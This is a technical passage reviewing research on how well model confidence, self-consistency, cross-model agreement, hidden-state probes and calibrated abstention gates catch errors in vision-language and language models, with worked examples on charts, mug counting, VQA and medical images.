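A small number of runs makes agreement look too high. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, at least two of three runs must match. Agreement is 100% in a quarter of cases and 67% in the rest, so it averages 75% rather than 50%. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove that this bias is always upward.

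As the number of runs grows, agreement between them approaches the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. Low agreement can warn of an error if the wrong answers are scattered, since no single one can then be very common. If a model is usually wrong and its wrong answers are all the same, agreement is high and gives no warning. On charts that three open-weight models usually misread, the most common wrong answer typically made up two thirds to three quarters of all wrong answers.

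Agreement still worked fairly well on those charts. Khanbayov and Kurban redrew each chart in eight styles, with the same data but different colours, fonts and plotting software, and compared each model's answers. Agreement among these answers ranked right answers above wrong ones better than token probability did for two of the three models, and about equally well for the third. It also worked better than agreement across eight runs on one version of the chart. Redrawing the chart can expose a reading that depends on a particular font or colour, which rerunning the model on the same picture may not.

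Agreement between runs is less reassuring on hard text questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that members of a graduate computer-science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong for 48% of the questions where at least 80% of the runs agreed. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate, and its runs agreed less often.

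Part of this agreement may have come from a preference for certain option letters rather than for the answers themselves. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 chose the same content under every ordering for only 56% of the questions. A few questions also seem to have ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys, so the true error rate may be somewhat below 48%.

### Errors that repeat every time

Any check that tests whether a model's answer stays the same will miss a consistent misreading. If a model adds 5 to every value it reads from a chart, it will read a bar of height 20 as 25 in every colour and font, and its answers will agree 100% of the time.

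In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026), Khanbayov and Kurban suggest changing the data so that the right answer changes by a known amount. If we double the bar to 40, the model reads 45. Doubling its first answer of 25 would give 50, so the mismatch exposes the error. If we instead add 10 to the original bar, the model reads 35, exactly 10 more than before, and the error stays hidden. For a model that reads every value as twice its size, adding 10 exposes the error and doubling hides it. Together, the two edits expose every error that multiplies the true value by a constant, adds a constant, or does both.

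The method requires us to know how the answer should change. That is easy to work out for a chart drawn from a table of numbers, but hard for the photograph of mugs. If we crop out the mug that the model misread and ask again, the correct count falls from 4 to 3, but the model's answer stays at 3. To recognize that its answer should have changed, we would need to know that the removed mug had no steam, which is what the model got wrong.

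### Agreement between models

If two models had nothing in common, the second would probably not repeat the first's mistakes, so asking it could help avoid errors the first makes consistently.

Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, independently, and pick among the three wrong options at random. They are both right 81% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore wrong about once in 250 times.

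Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time. They then give the same wrong answer to 3% of questions and are both right on 85%. About one in 30 of the answers they agree on is therefore wrong, although neither model has become less accurate.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to more than 14,000 four-option text questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often, but accurate models also matched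 more often without either connection.

The same pattern appears in later work, again on text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same option on ten of 14 science questions that both got wrong, about twice the rate expected from each model's answer tendencies.

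Wrong answer keys probably inflate these figures. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer, and the evaluator will record a shared error. This may also partly explain why accurate models seem to share more errors. They make fewer real mistakes, so wrong keys account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined 17 vision-language models from eight families. Based on the correlation between their errors, the 17 models were equivalent to only about three independent voters. On a large set of everyday visual questions, a weighted vote scored 86.7% and the best single model scored 86.3%. The best model was right but outvoted on 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, depending on the test. The correlations measure whether models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer, so difficult questions alone could produce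 some of the correlation. The cases where the best model was outvoted are more direct evidence that shared mistakes can defeat a correct model.

Agreement between models can still predict accuracy very well. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) asked four commercial models which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. Each model's rate of agreement with the majority had a 0.998 correlation with its accuracy. This worked because most of the models read most of the charts correctly. A filter that keeps only the questions that every model in a panel fails removes the questions where a majority would be right.

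### A classifier on the model's internal states

Between its input and its output, a model computes a long list of numbers at each layer and each token, known as a hidden state. A small classifier, called a probe, can learn to predict errors from it. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the simplest version:

$$\hat{p}(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w^\top h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

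Here $h$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length. To find the weights, a researcher collects many of the model's answers, marks each one right or wrong, and adjusts $w$ until the formula predicts the marks as well as possible. The model itself doesn't change. The confidence score is 1 minus the predicted chance of an error.

*HALP* (2026) probes the internal states of vision-language models to predict the risk of hallucination before they generate any tokens.

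*CLOSE* (2026) gives evidence that a model's hidden states contain information that is missing from its output. It used probes to test whether objects the model mentioned were in the picture, and the probes worked best around the middle layers. It then grouped the mentions by the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the object was there. Within a group, that probability separated real objects from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77. Adding the hidden states raised this to between 0.65 and 0.86. These figures come from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open-weight model.

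A probe may detect the steady mug miscount when the other scores miss it. The middle layers might still hold some information about the clear air above the mug, even though the final layers give 98% to "3". If the probe was trained on similar conflicts, it could predict a 70% chance of an error. It couldn't use that information if the vision encoder never recorded the clear air.

A probe can also learn a shortcut. If the model often miscounts in training, the probe may learn to recognise counting questions and predict a high chance of error for all of them. This would raise its AUROC on a test that mixes counting with easier tasks, but wouldn't help a user tell a right count from a wrong one. A probe also needs access to the hidden states, which people using a commercial model through its website don't have.

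### Unstated signals and missing signals

When a model states 90% confidence in a wrong answer, it may have a usable signal that it doesn't report, or no signal at all. Qwen's results on food photographs include both cases. Under blur and reduced resolution, token probability ranked errors well, while stated confidence hardly varied. In severe low light, token probability was barely better than chance, so asking the model to report it more faithfully would have gained almost nothing.

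Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often the evidence for the right answer is present when a model gets a question wrong. They asked two 7-billion-parameter models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. If a model calls a red traffic light green, for example, they examine the visual tokens that cover the light. At every layer, they test whether those tokens resemble the word "red" more than "green", "blue" and other colours. They also test whether the tokens identify a traffic light.

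By this test, the evidence was present in 84% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. After allowing for mistakes by the probe, Veikherman and colleagues put the lowest plausible shares at 77.5% and 61%. Increasing the models' attention to the object in question corrected errors with detected evidence at twice the rate of other errors, which suggests that the probe was detecting real evidence.

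Zhang reports that on 83 pictures where blurring the relevant region barely affected a model's output, a probe on the vision encoder could tell the blurred version from the original 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models changed their answer on only 2% to 11% of these pictures. But detecting blur is easier than detecting steam, and a model that answers correctly from the rest of the picture doesn't need to change its answer. The result shows that some visual information goes unused, but it doesn't show that using it would have corrected the answer.

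Veikherman and colleagues' figures don't mean that a confidence score could catch 70% or 84% of the errors, because their probe is given the object's location and correct colour and checks whether the model's visual tokens support that colour. A confidence score has to work without the right answer. It would have to be low when the tokens support red but the model answers green, yet stay high on the many pictures where the tokens are ambiguous and the model is right. Colour is also simpler than counting, which requires the model to find every mug, check each one for steam and keep track of the total. These results don't show how many miscounts a probe could detect.

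## What happens to a confidence gate when the questions get harder

Someone has to choose a confidence gate's threshold before the questions arrive, usually by testing the model on ordinary questions with known answers. If later questions are harder, the model will get more of them wrong, and its wrong answers may also carry higher confidence than before. More errors usually make the gate defer more answers, which an operator can notice. But high-confidence errors can pass the gate, so the operator may not notice that the model is getting more answers wrong.

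### Choosing a threshold

Researchers call this selective prediction, and it goes back to work on character recognition in the 1950s. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) applied it to questions about images. They were thinking of people with visual impairments, who may be unable to check an answer against the picture.

An operator has to weigh a gate's coverage against its risk, the error rate among the answers it accepts. If $c_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer to question $i$ and $t$ is the threshold,

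$$\text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t]}$$

To set the threshold $t$, an operator runs the model on labelled questions and picks the lowest value that keeps the risk at or below a target, such as 5%. A lower threshold accepts more answers, but a larger share of them are usually wrong.

A strict risk target can make a gate reject most questions, even ordinary ones. Whitehead and colleagues tested several models on VQA v2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs. Their most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, got 70% right. At a risk of 1%, a gate using the model's own answer probability could accept only 6.8% of the questions. A small network trained to predict whether each answer was right raised this to 15.6%. A perfect gate could have accepted about 66%. At a risk of 10%, the two tested gates accepted 54%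 and 56%, so the trained network helped mainly when the target was strict.

The right target depends on what an error costs. Whitehead and colleagues also scored each gate by giving up to one point for a right answer, subtracting $c$ points for a wrong one and giving zero for a deferral. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it earns $p - c(1-p)$ points on average, which is more than zero when

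$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the confidence is calibrated, the confidence threshold for answering should be 50% for an error penalty of one point, 91% for ten points and 99% for a hundred. With the hundred-point penalty, CLIP-ViL lost 2,163 points per 100 questions when it had to answer everything. It gained 8 points with the trained network as a gate, and would have gained 70 with a perfect gate.

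Thresholds carry over well when the new questions come from the same source. In an appendix, Whitehead and colleagues set thresholds for another model, VisualBERT, on one part of VQA v2 and applied them to another part. For risk targets between 1% and 20%, using these thresholds changed the risk by at most 0.25 percentage points.

### The same threshold on harder questions

Suppose a gate accepts 90% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 ordinary questions right, the gate accepts 810 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 2.4% of the accepted answers are wrong.

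If the questions get harder and the model answers only 300 of 1,000 correctly, a gate that still accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones will accept 270 right answers and 140 wrong ones. If the model is also more confident in its errors, so that 80% of them pass, the number of wrong answers accepted rises to 560.

| Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers that pass | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
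|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 20% | 830 | 2.4% |
| Harder | 300 | 20% | 410 | 34% |
| Harder, with more confident errors | 300 | 80% | 830 | 67% |

The error among accepted answers depends on two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{wrong accepted}}{\text{right accepted}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{right answers}} \times \frac{\text{share of wrong answers that pass}}{\text{share of right answers that pass}}$$

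The first ratio rises from 1/9 on ordinary questions to 7/3 on harder ones, a 21-fold increase. The rise in confident errors only quadruples the second ratio. Most of the damage in this example therefore comes from the fall in accuracy, and it would happen even if the gate separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

An operator could notice that fall if the wrong answers still had low confidence, because the gate would accept 410 answers instead of 830. When they have high confidence, the gate accepts 830 and sends 170 to a person, just as it did with the ordinary questions, so the deferral rate doesn't show the fall. Someone would have to check the accepted answers. A random sample of ten would contain about seven errors on the harder questions and usually none on the ordinary ones.

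Ferdous found that Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy collapsed on food photographs in severe low light, while its average token probability barely fell.

### Hard questions mixed with ordinary ones

Hard questions will often be mixed with ordinary ones. If 100 of the 1,000 questions are hard ones with confident errors and the other 900 are ordinary, the gate still accepts 830 answers, but about 74 of them (8.9%) are now wrong. The 100 hard questions account for 56 of those errors.

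Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) tried this with real questions in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*. They mixed questions from VQA v2 with questions from AdVQA, which people wrote to fool a live model, and set every threshold using VQA v2 alone.

With a 5% error target, a gate using the OFA-Large model's answer probability accepted 53.7% of the ordinary test questions, and 4.95% of the accepted answers were wrong. When a tenth of the questions came from AdVQA, the error rate among accepted answers rose by almost a third, to 6.50%, while coverage fell only to 51.4%. An operator could easily overlook such a small drop in coverage.

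We can estimate the gate's results on AdVQA questions by assuming that its results on ordinary questions stayed the same. The gate accepted roughly three in ten AdVQA answers, compared with more than half of the ordinary ones, so the model's confidence did fall, although including ordinary questions made the drop look smaller in the combined results. About 31% of the accepted AdVQA answers were still wrong. The gate accepted about 18% of the model's wrong answers on AdVQA, up from 12% on ordinary questions, and only 44% of its right answers, down from 66%. The model was less accurate on AdVQA, and its confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both contributed to the error rate among accepted answers.

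The table shows how the largest share of questions that OFA-Large could answer at a 5% error rate changed as more of the questions came from AdVQA. The trained selector is a network that predicts whether an answer is right, like the one Whitehead and colleagues used.

| Share of questions from AdVQA | Coverage, answer probability | Coverage, trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.8% | 59.4% |
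| 10% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| 33% | 21.0% | 30.9% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 19.7% |
| 67% | 0.5% | 10.3% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the threshold that turned out best for each mixture. Dancette and colleagues also tested thresholds chosen on ordinary questions, using the score that subtracts a hundred points for each error. Per 100 questions, the trained selector scored 18.8 points when all the questions were ordinary and 10.3 when a tenth came from AdVQA. When a third came from AdVQA, it scored −12.9, which is worse than the zero it would have scored by deferring every question.

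Difficulty alone doesn't explain these results. Dancette and colleagues also mixed VQA v2 with VizWiz, a set of questions that people with visual impairments asked about their own smartphone photographs. A smaller model, OFA-Base, answered 48% of the questions correctly when half came from VizWiz and 59% when half came from AdVQA. Yet at a 5% error rate, its trained selector could accept 22% of the questions in the VizWiz mixture and only 16% in the AdVQA mixture.

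Dancette and colleagues attribute this to the visual differences between VizWiz and VQA v2, which make it easier for models to tell the two apart. A selector can respond to blur and bad framing in a photograph. But AdVQA uses the same kind of everyday photograph as VQA v2, and its questions often look ordinary too.

### Less evidence, similar confidence

Removing part of the evidence is another way to make a question harder. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model saw up to 18 still frames from each video and stated its confidence. When the gate accepted nearly everything, 23.6% of the accepted answers were wrong. Raising the threshold cut the error rate to 9.4%, and the gate still accepted answers to 63.7% of the questions.

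Ortiz then showed the model only six frames per video. At the same threshold, the gate deferred more questions, reducing coverage to 53.7%, and the error among accepted answers stayed at about 9%, which is what an operator would want. Ortiz still concludes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect a lack of evidence, because its median stayed at 0.9.

Many answers can fall below the gate's threshold without moving the median, so the median is a poor guide here. A third of the questions also asked about things that may be visible in a single frame, so losing frames may not make them much harder. But the gate accepted fewer than 200 answers in each condition, so the true error rates could differ by several points. Confidence changed less than one might expect when two thirds of the frames were removed, but the experiment doesn't show that the gate failed.

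### A score that accepts everything

A confidence gate can't filter answers well when a model gives almost all of them the same score. Erol (March 2026) found something close to this in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, while comparing two models meant for small devices. One was a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to four bits per weight, and the other was SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters.

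Erol ran both models on 2,000 questions from VQA v2 and used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence score. Only 55.6% of Qwen's answers were right, but its mean confidence was 0.999 and every answer scored at least 0.9, so a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would have admitted all the wrong answers. SmolVLM2 was less accurate, at 47.8%, but its confidence scores were more spread out and its calibration error was lower (0.228 versus 0.443 for Qwen).

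The pattern reversed on COCO Captions, where the models had to describe a photograph. Qwen's mean confidence was 0.998, and under Erol's marking, 91.1% of its captions were right, so its calibration error fell to 0.087. SmolVLM2 got 92.2% right but became badly underconfident, with most of its confidence scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its calibration error rose to 0.431.

No single threshold worked for both tasks. With SmolVLM2, a threshold of 0.7 would accept 54% of the VQA v2 answers, about half of them wrong, but only nine of the 2,000 captions. A threshold of 0.4 would accept 88% of the captions, about 7% of them wrong, but also 99% of the VQA v2 answers, 52% of them wrong.

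Erol warns that short answers may explain part of Qwen's near-constant score. When a model trained to follow instructions generates only a word or two, the most likely token can have a probability close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. Whatever the cause, a gate with an ordinary threshold would accept every answer.

The scores may still be somewhat useful, because even scores as close as 0.9990 and 0.9999 could rank answers correctly. Erol reports the scores' average and range but not their AUROC, which would measure how well they rank answers. Token probability ranked answers well on food photographs for the similar compressed Qwen model that Ferdous tested. A threshold with more decimal places might therefore recover some of the ranking, but an operator would have to find that threshold separately for each task.

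The caption results need more caution than the VQA v2 results. Erol counted a caption as right if it shared a single content word with the reference, so a caption with serious mistakes could pass. An image can also be described accurately in many ways, which lowers the probability of each word. That may account for much of SmolVLM2's underconfidence. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in size, design and numerical precision, so it can't show which of these caused their results to differ.

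### What a conformal guarantee assumes

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use labelled examples to provide guarantees about any model's future outputs. The original form gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Related methods limit the error among the answers a gate accepts.

*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes one such procedure for claims about images:

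1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labelled data.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted claims in a labelled calibration set and the number that are wrong.
3. From these counts, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. If there is none, accept nothing.

The bound matters because a gate can look good by luck on a small calibration set. If the true error rate were 5%, a run of 59 right answers would happen slightly less than 5% of the time. An operator who fixed one threshold in advance and saw 59 accepted answers with no errors could therefore claim, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5%. To claim at most 1%, the operator would need 299 accepted answers with no errors.

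Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the procedure divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, the operator would need 149 error-free answers at a single threshold for a 5% error limit and 757 for a 1% limit. Any errors would raise these numbers.

All of this assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that if the two groups were shuffled together, no one could tell which group a question came from. The errors on the calibration questions are then a fair sample of the errors on the new ones.

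In the earlier example, the gate accepted 830 answers to ordinary questions, and 20 were wrong. With the threshold fixed in advance, an operator could be 95% confident that the true error rate was at most about 3.5%. If the next 1,000 questions are hard ones with confident errors, 67% of the accepted answers will be wrong. The calculation was correct, but it used only the old questions, which don't show how the model performs on the new ones.

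Adding hard questions to the calibration set solves part of the problem. Suppose a tenth of the calibration questions and a tenth of the new questions are hard. The operator can then validly certify an average error rate of about 11%. But the guarantee applies only to the average. Two thirds of the accepted answers to hard questions are still wrong, so a user who mostly asks hard questions gets little protection.

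### Measured confidence on medical images

Researchers have also measured confident errors directly on medical images. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on X-rays of children's wrists. For each X-ray, the models had to say whether there was a fracture and give a confidence score from 0 to 100.

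Gemini gave a confidence score of 90 for 99.4% of the images and never went below 90. Its average was 90.0 on both right and wrong answers. Claude averaged 79.0 when right and 79.2 when wrong. GPT-4o averaged 56.1 when right and 65.4 when wrong, apparently because it mostly gave high scores to "yes" and low scores to "no", whether or not the answer was correct. A gate with a threshold of 80 would have accepted all of Gemini's answers. With GPT-4o, it would mainly have accepted reports of fractures and deferred reports of no fracture.

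The researchers also combined each answer with its score to rank the images from least to most likely to show a fracture. The resulting AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.52, close to chance. These models are several generations old, so the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to current ones. But the X-rays were real and nobody had selected them to fool the models, so confident errors do not require an adversarial filter.

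*Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* similarly found almost no difference in confidence between right and wrong answers on breast-tissue images in a masked test condition. Mean confidence was 67.6 out of 100, and accuracy was about 50%. A gate with a threshold of 90 might have deferred many of these answers, but it would have deferred right and wrong ones at nearly the same rate.

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested thresholds more systematically in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, running five open-weight models on three sets of medical image questions. The images included X-rays, scans and tissue slides. One rule they tested, which a hospital with no labelled questions might use, accepts every answer with confidence of at least 0.8. In 12 of the 28 cases where this rule accepted any answers, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong.

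Setting the threshold from labelled questions without a safety margin didn't solve the problem. Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that kept the error on the labelled questions within 20%. On new questions, the error exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 trials. When they used an upper bound like the one in the conformal procedure, the error exceeded 20% in only one of 210 trials, where it was 20.3%. The guarantee therefore worked well when new questions came from the same source as the labelled ones.

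On SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and scans, Khanmohammadi and colleagues could certify only 48% to 55% of answers from each of the three most accurate models at a 20% error limit, using the best available confidence score for each model. On a set of pathology questions, they could certify no answers from any model. At a 5% limit, they could certify no answers on any of the three sets, even after training new confidence scores on medical questions. They chose these limits as illustrations and don't suggest that a 20% error rate would be acceptable in a clinic.

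On SLAKE, the guarantee for questions from "the same source" covered only new questions about familiar images. The dataset has about 12 questions per image, and questions about the same image appeared in both the calibration and test halves. Before any training on medical questions, the best confidence score certified 11.5% of answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues then repeated the calculation, pooling the five models and treating images instead of questions as the independent units. Under this stricter calculation, no score without such training certified any answers.

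A real hospital would face larger changes than this. Khanmohammadi and colleagues state that the guarantee no longer applies if the scanner, mix of cases or style of question changes, and that the hospital would then have to label new questions and certify again. Their questions come from benchmarks, and an AI model marked the answers, so the results don't measure the error rate of any working clinic.

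### How often hard questions arrive

A gate is still useful on ordinary questions. In Ortiz's first test, it cut the error rate among accepted answers by more than half. When a tenth of the questions came from AdVQA, OFA-Large would have been wrong about 25% of the time without a gate. With one, 6.5% of accepted answers were wrong, which was above the 5% target.

Filtered tests also overstate how common hard questions are, because they leave out the questions that models get right. The gate in the worked example has an error rate of 2.4% on ordinary questions and 67% on hard ones with confident errors. If one question in 100 is hard, the overall error rate among accepted answers is about 3.1%. That rate stays below 5% as long as fewer than about 4% of questions are hard.

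The 80% pass rate for wrong answers may also be too high for ordinary errors, because a filter can select a model's most confident mistakes even when the model is well calibrated on the full pool. If so, an operator who applies the filtered test's rate to ordinary errors will underestimate how many of them the gate stops.

The counts that test-makers publish do not measure how common hard questions are in normal use. People writing questions for AdVQA fooled the model in 38% of their attempts, by the checkers' count, but they were trying to fool it. Operators can measure the share of hard questions only by sampling their own traffic, because it depends on who uses the system and which pictures they ask about.

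A confidence threshold that works well on average can also fail for a user who asks mostly hard questions. Suppose one in every 200 questions sent to a photo service is a difficult counting question, but a café uses the service only to count steaming mugs. The service's overall error rate may be very low even though most of the answers the café accepts are wrong. The same can happen over time, for example if a camera's pictures are clear by day and almost unreadable at night.

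The hard questions so far either arose naturally or were written by people to be difficult, using unaltered photographs. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) shows that deliberate changes to an image can also make a gate misleading. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic therefore doesn't indicate how often the gate will fail when someone is trying to defeat it.

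## Whether training and extra checks can restore the warning

A person who is given the wrong mug count with 95% confidence has no reason to check it. A developer could try to correct the model's confidence, train the model to decline such questions, or use something other than the model to check the picture. Some of these remedies reduce a published calibration error without making the wrong count easier to catch.

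### Rescaling the scores

The cheapest remedy leaves the model alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that temperature scaling could correct overconfidence in classifiers. An operator picks one number, the temperature $T$, that makes the scores fit the model's accuracy on labelled questions, and applies it to every later score. For a single confidence $c$, the adjusted confidence $c'$ satisfies

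$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1/T}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them away from it.

Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.5 on clean food photographs and used the same value on damaged ones. Calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photographs but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light.

These figures match what the formula does to Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares those odds to 81 to 1, or 98.8%, which is almost exactly the model's accuracy on clean photographs. In severe low light, its stated confidence was still about 87%. The same temperature raises that to 98%, although only 22% of the answers were right. Because the model was slightly underconfident on clean photographs, the fit raised every score, including those on almost unreadable photographs.

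The formula also keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change and the wrong mug count is no easier to catch. (A temperature applied to the probabilities of several options at once can reorder questions slightly, but it never changes which option the model prefers.)

Rescaling works best when all of a model's answers are overconfident in much the same way. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) followed four families of small open language models through their training. A late stage that trains models towards preferred responses raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 points but hardly changed accuracy. After Moon fitted a temperature to each version, the calibration errors before and after that stage differed by at most 0.015.

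Moon also fitted a more flexible rescaling on one set of factual text questions and used it on another. When it was fitted on TriviaQA, a gate with a 75% threshold did worse on PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, than a gate that rejected every answer. When it was fitted on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the gate was merely cautious. An operator therefore needs labels from the kind of question the model will face, though perhaps not many. For one model, the gate's score was below zero with 100 labelled questions, above zero with 200, and only a little higher with 2,540.

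### Marking that rewards guessing

Suppose two models are each certain to answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. One guesses on those 40 and gets 10 right, while the other replies "I don't know" to all of them.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70 | 60 |
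| 1 point | 40 | 60 |
| 3 points | −20 | 60 |

Most tests use the marking in the first row. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that this marking keeps models guessing, because developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. By the same rule as Whitehead and colleagues' score, a penalty of 3 points makes guessing worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right.

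This argument explains why a model guesses, but it explains less well why the model states 90% confidence in its guess. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model could guess and state 25% confidence without losing any accuracy. Right-or-wrong marking neither penalizes nor rewards an honest percentage.

Some tests already score abstention separately, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS (*The Missing "I Don't Know"*, 2026). The *Nature* version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual text questions and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. All four declined more questions as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

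In a simple check in the same experiment, the model answered each question twice and declined if the two answers were inconsistent. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Under ordinary marking, which counts only right answers, its score drops by 7 percentage points. If each wrong answer instead loses one point, its average score rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

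### Whether models respond to the stakes

A model can decline more often without weighing its chance of being right. Moon told 12 versions of small open models to decline if their chance of being right was below 75%. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, Moon raised the stated threshold from 50% to 90%, which should have made the models decline more often, but the share they declined fell by 0.8 percentage points.

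Larger models respond to a stated threshold but don't follow it closely. Moon cites a result from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports the opposite failure. Models kept answering as the penalty grew, and their average scores turned negative, especially on harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are adversarially filtered. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer didn't help.

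Developers can also put the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several responses to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TIAR* (2026) shows that if a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, a model does best by declining whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

*KARL* (2026) found that these fixed rewards can instead teach a model to decline far too often early in training, and that the model may not recover. On a hard question, the sampled responses are often all wrong answers or abstentions, so the abstentions score highest. Once the model declines everything, all its responses score zero and there is no right answer to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues'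 proposal.

Learned abstention can also be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decline when its estimated chance of being right fell below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, it answered about 1% of questions. When Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered at least 93%. According to Moon, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) had more success with a separate model for each penalty. At high penalties, these models outperformed a confidence threshold.

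Most of this work uses text alone, but *HumblePRM* (2026) trained a vision-language model to decline when a picture is ambiguous, and rewarded individual steps of its reasoning. On 931 questions, the model declined for lack of visual evidence 62% of the time, up from 49% before training. Training that rewarded only the final outcome left the rate at 48%. A reward based only on the outcome is the same whether the model missed the ambiguity or noticed it and answered anyway.

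This may not help with the mugs. A person can see clearly which ones are steaming, so the photograph isn't ambiguous, and a model that misreads it may detect nothing uncertain in it.

### Training the confidence score

VL-Calibration, the method that Xiao and colleagues developed, trains the percentage itself. A right answer earns a point, and the reward falls by the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $c$, the average deduction is

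$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)\,c^2,$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average and stating 95% costs about 0.27.

The model first describes the image and then reasons about it, and it gives each part its own score. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the visual score $v$ and the reasoning score $r$:

$$c = \frac{2vr}{v+r}$$

If the model gives 0.2 to its description and 0.9 to its reasoning, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean, $0.36/1.1$, or about 0.33. An ordinary average would be 0.55, so the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower score. If the two scores were independent probabilities and the answer needed both parts to be right, the chance of a correct answer would be 0.18, so 0.33 would still be too high. Training can compensate for this because it pushes the combined score towards the model's actual accuracy.

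The training problems have answer keys, but nobody has marked whether each description is right. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate how certain the description is. They hide 80% of the picture and measure how much this changes the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its description. A large change suggests the description depends on the picture. They also measure how concentrated those probabilities are, and reward the model when its visual score follows a combination of the two measures.

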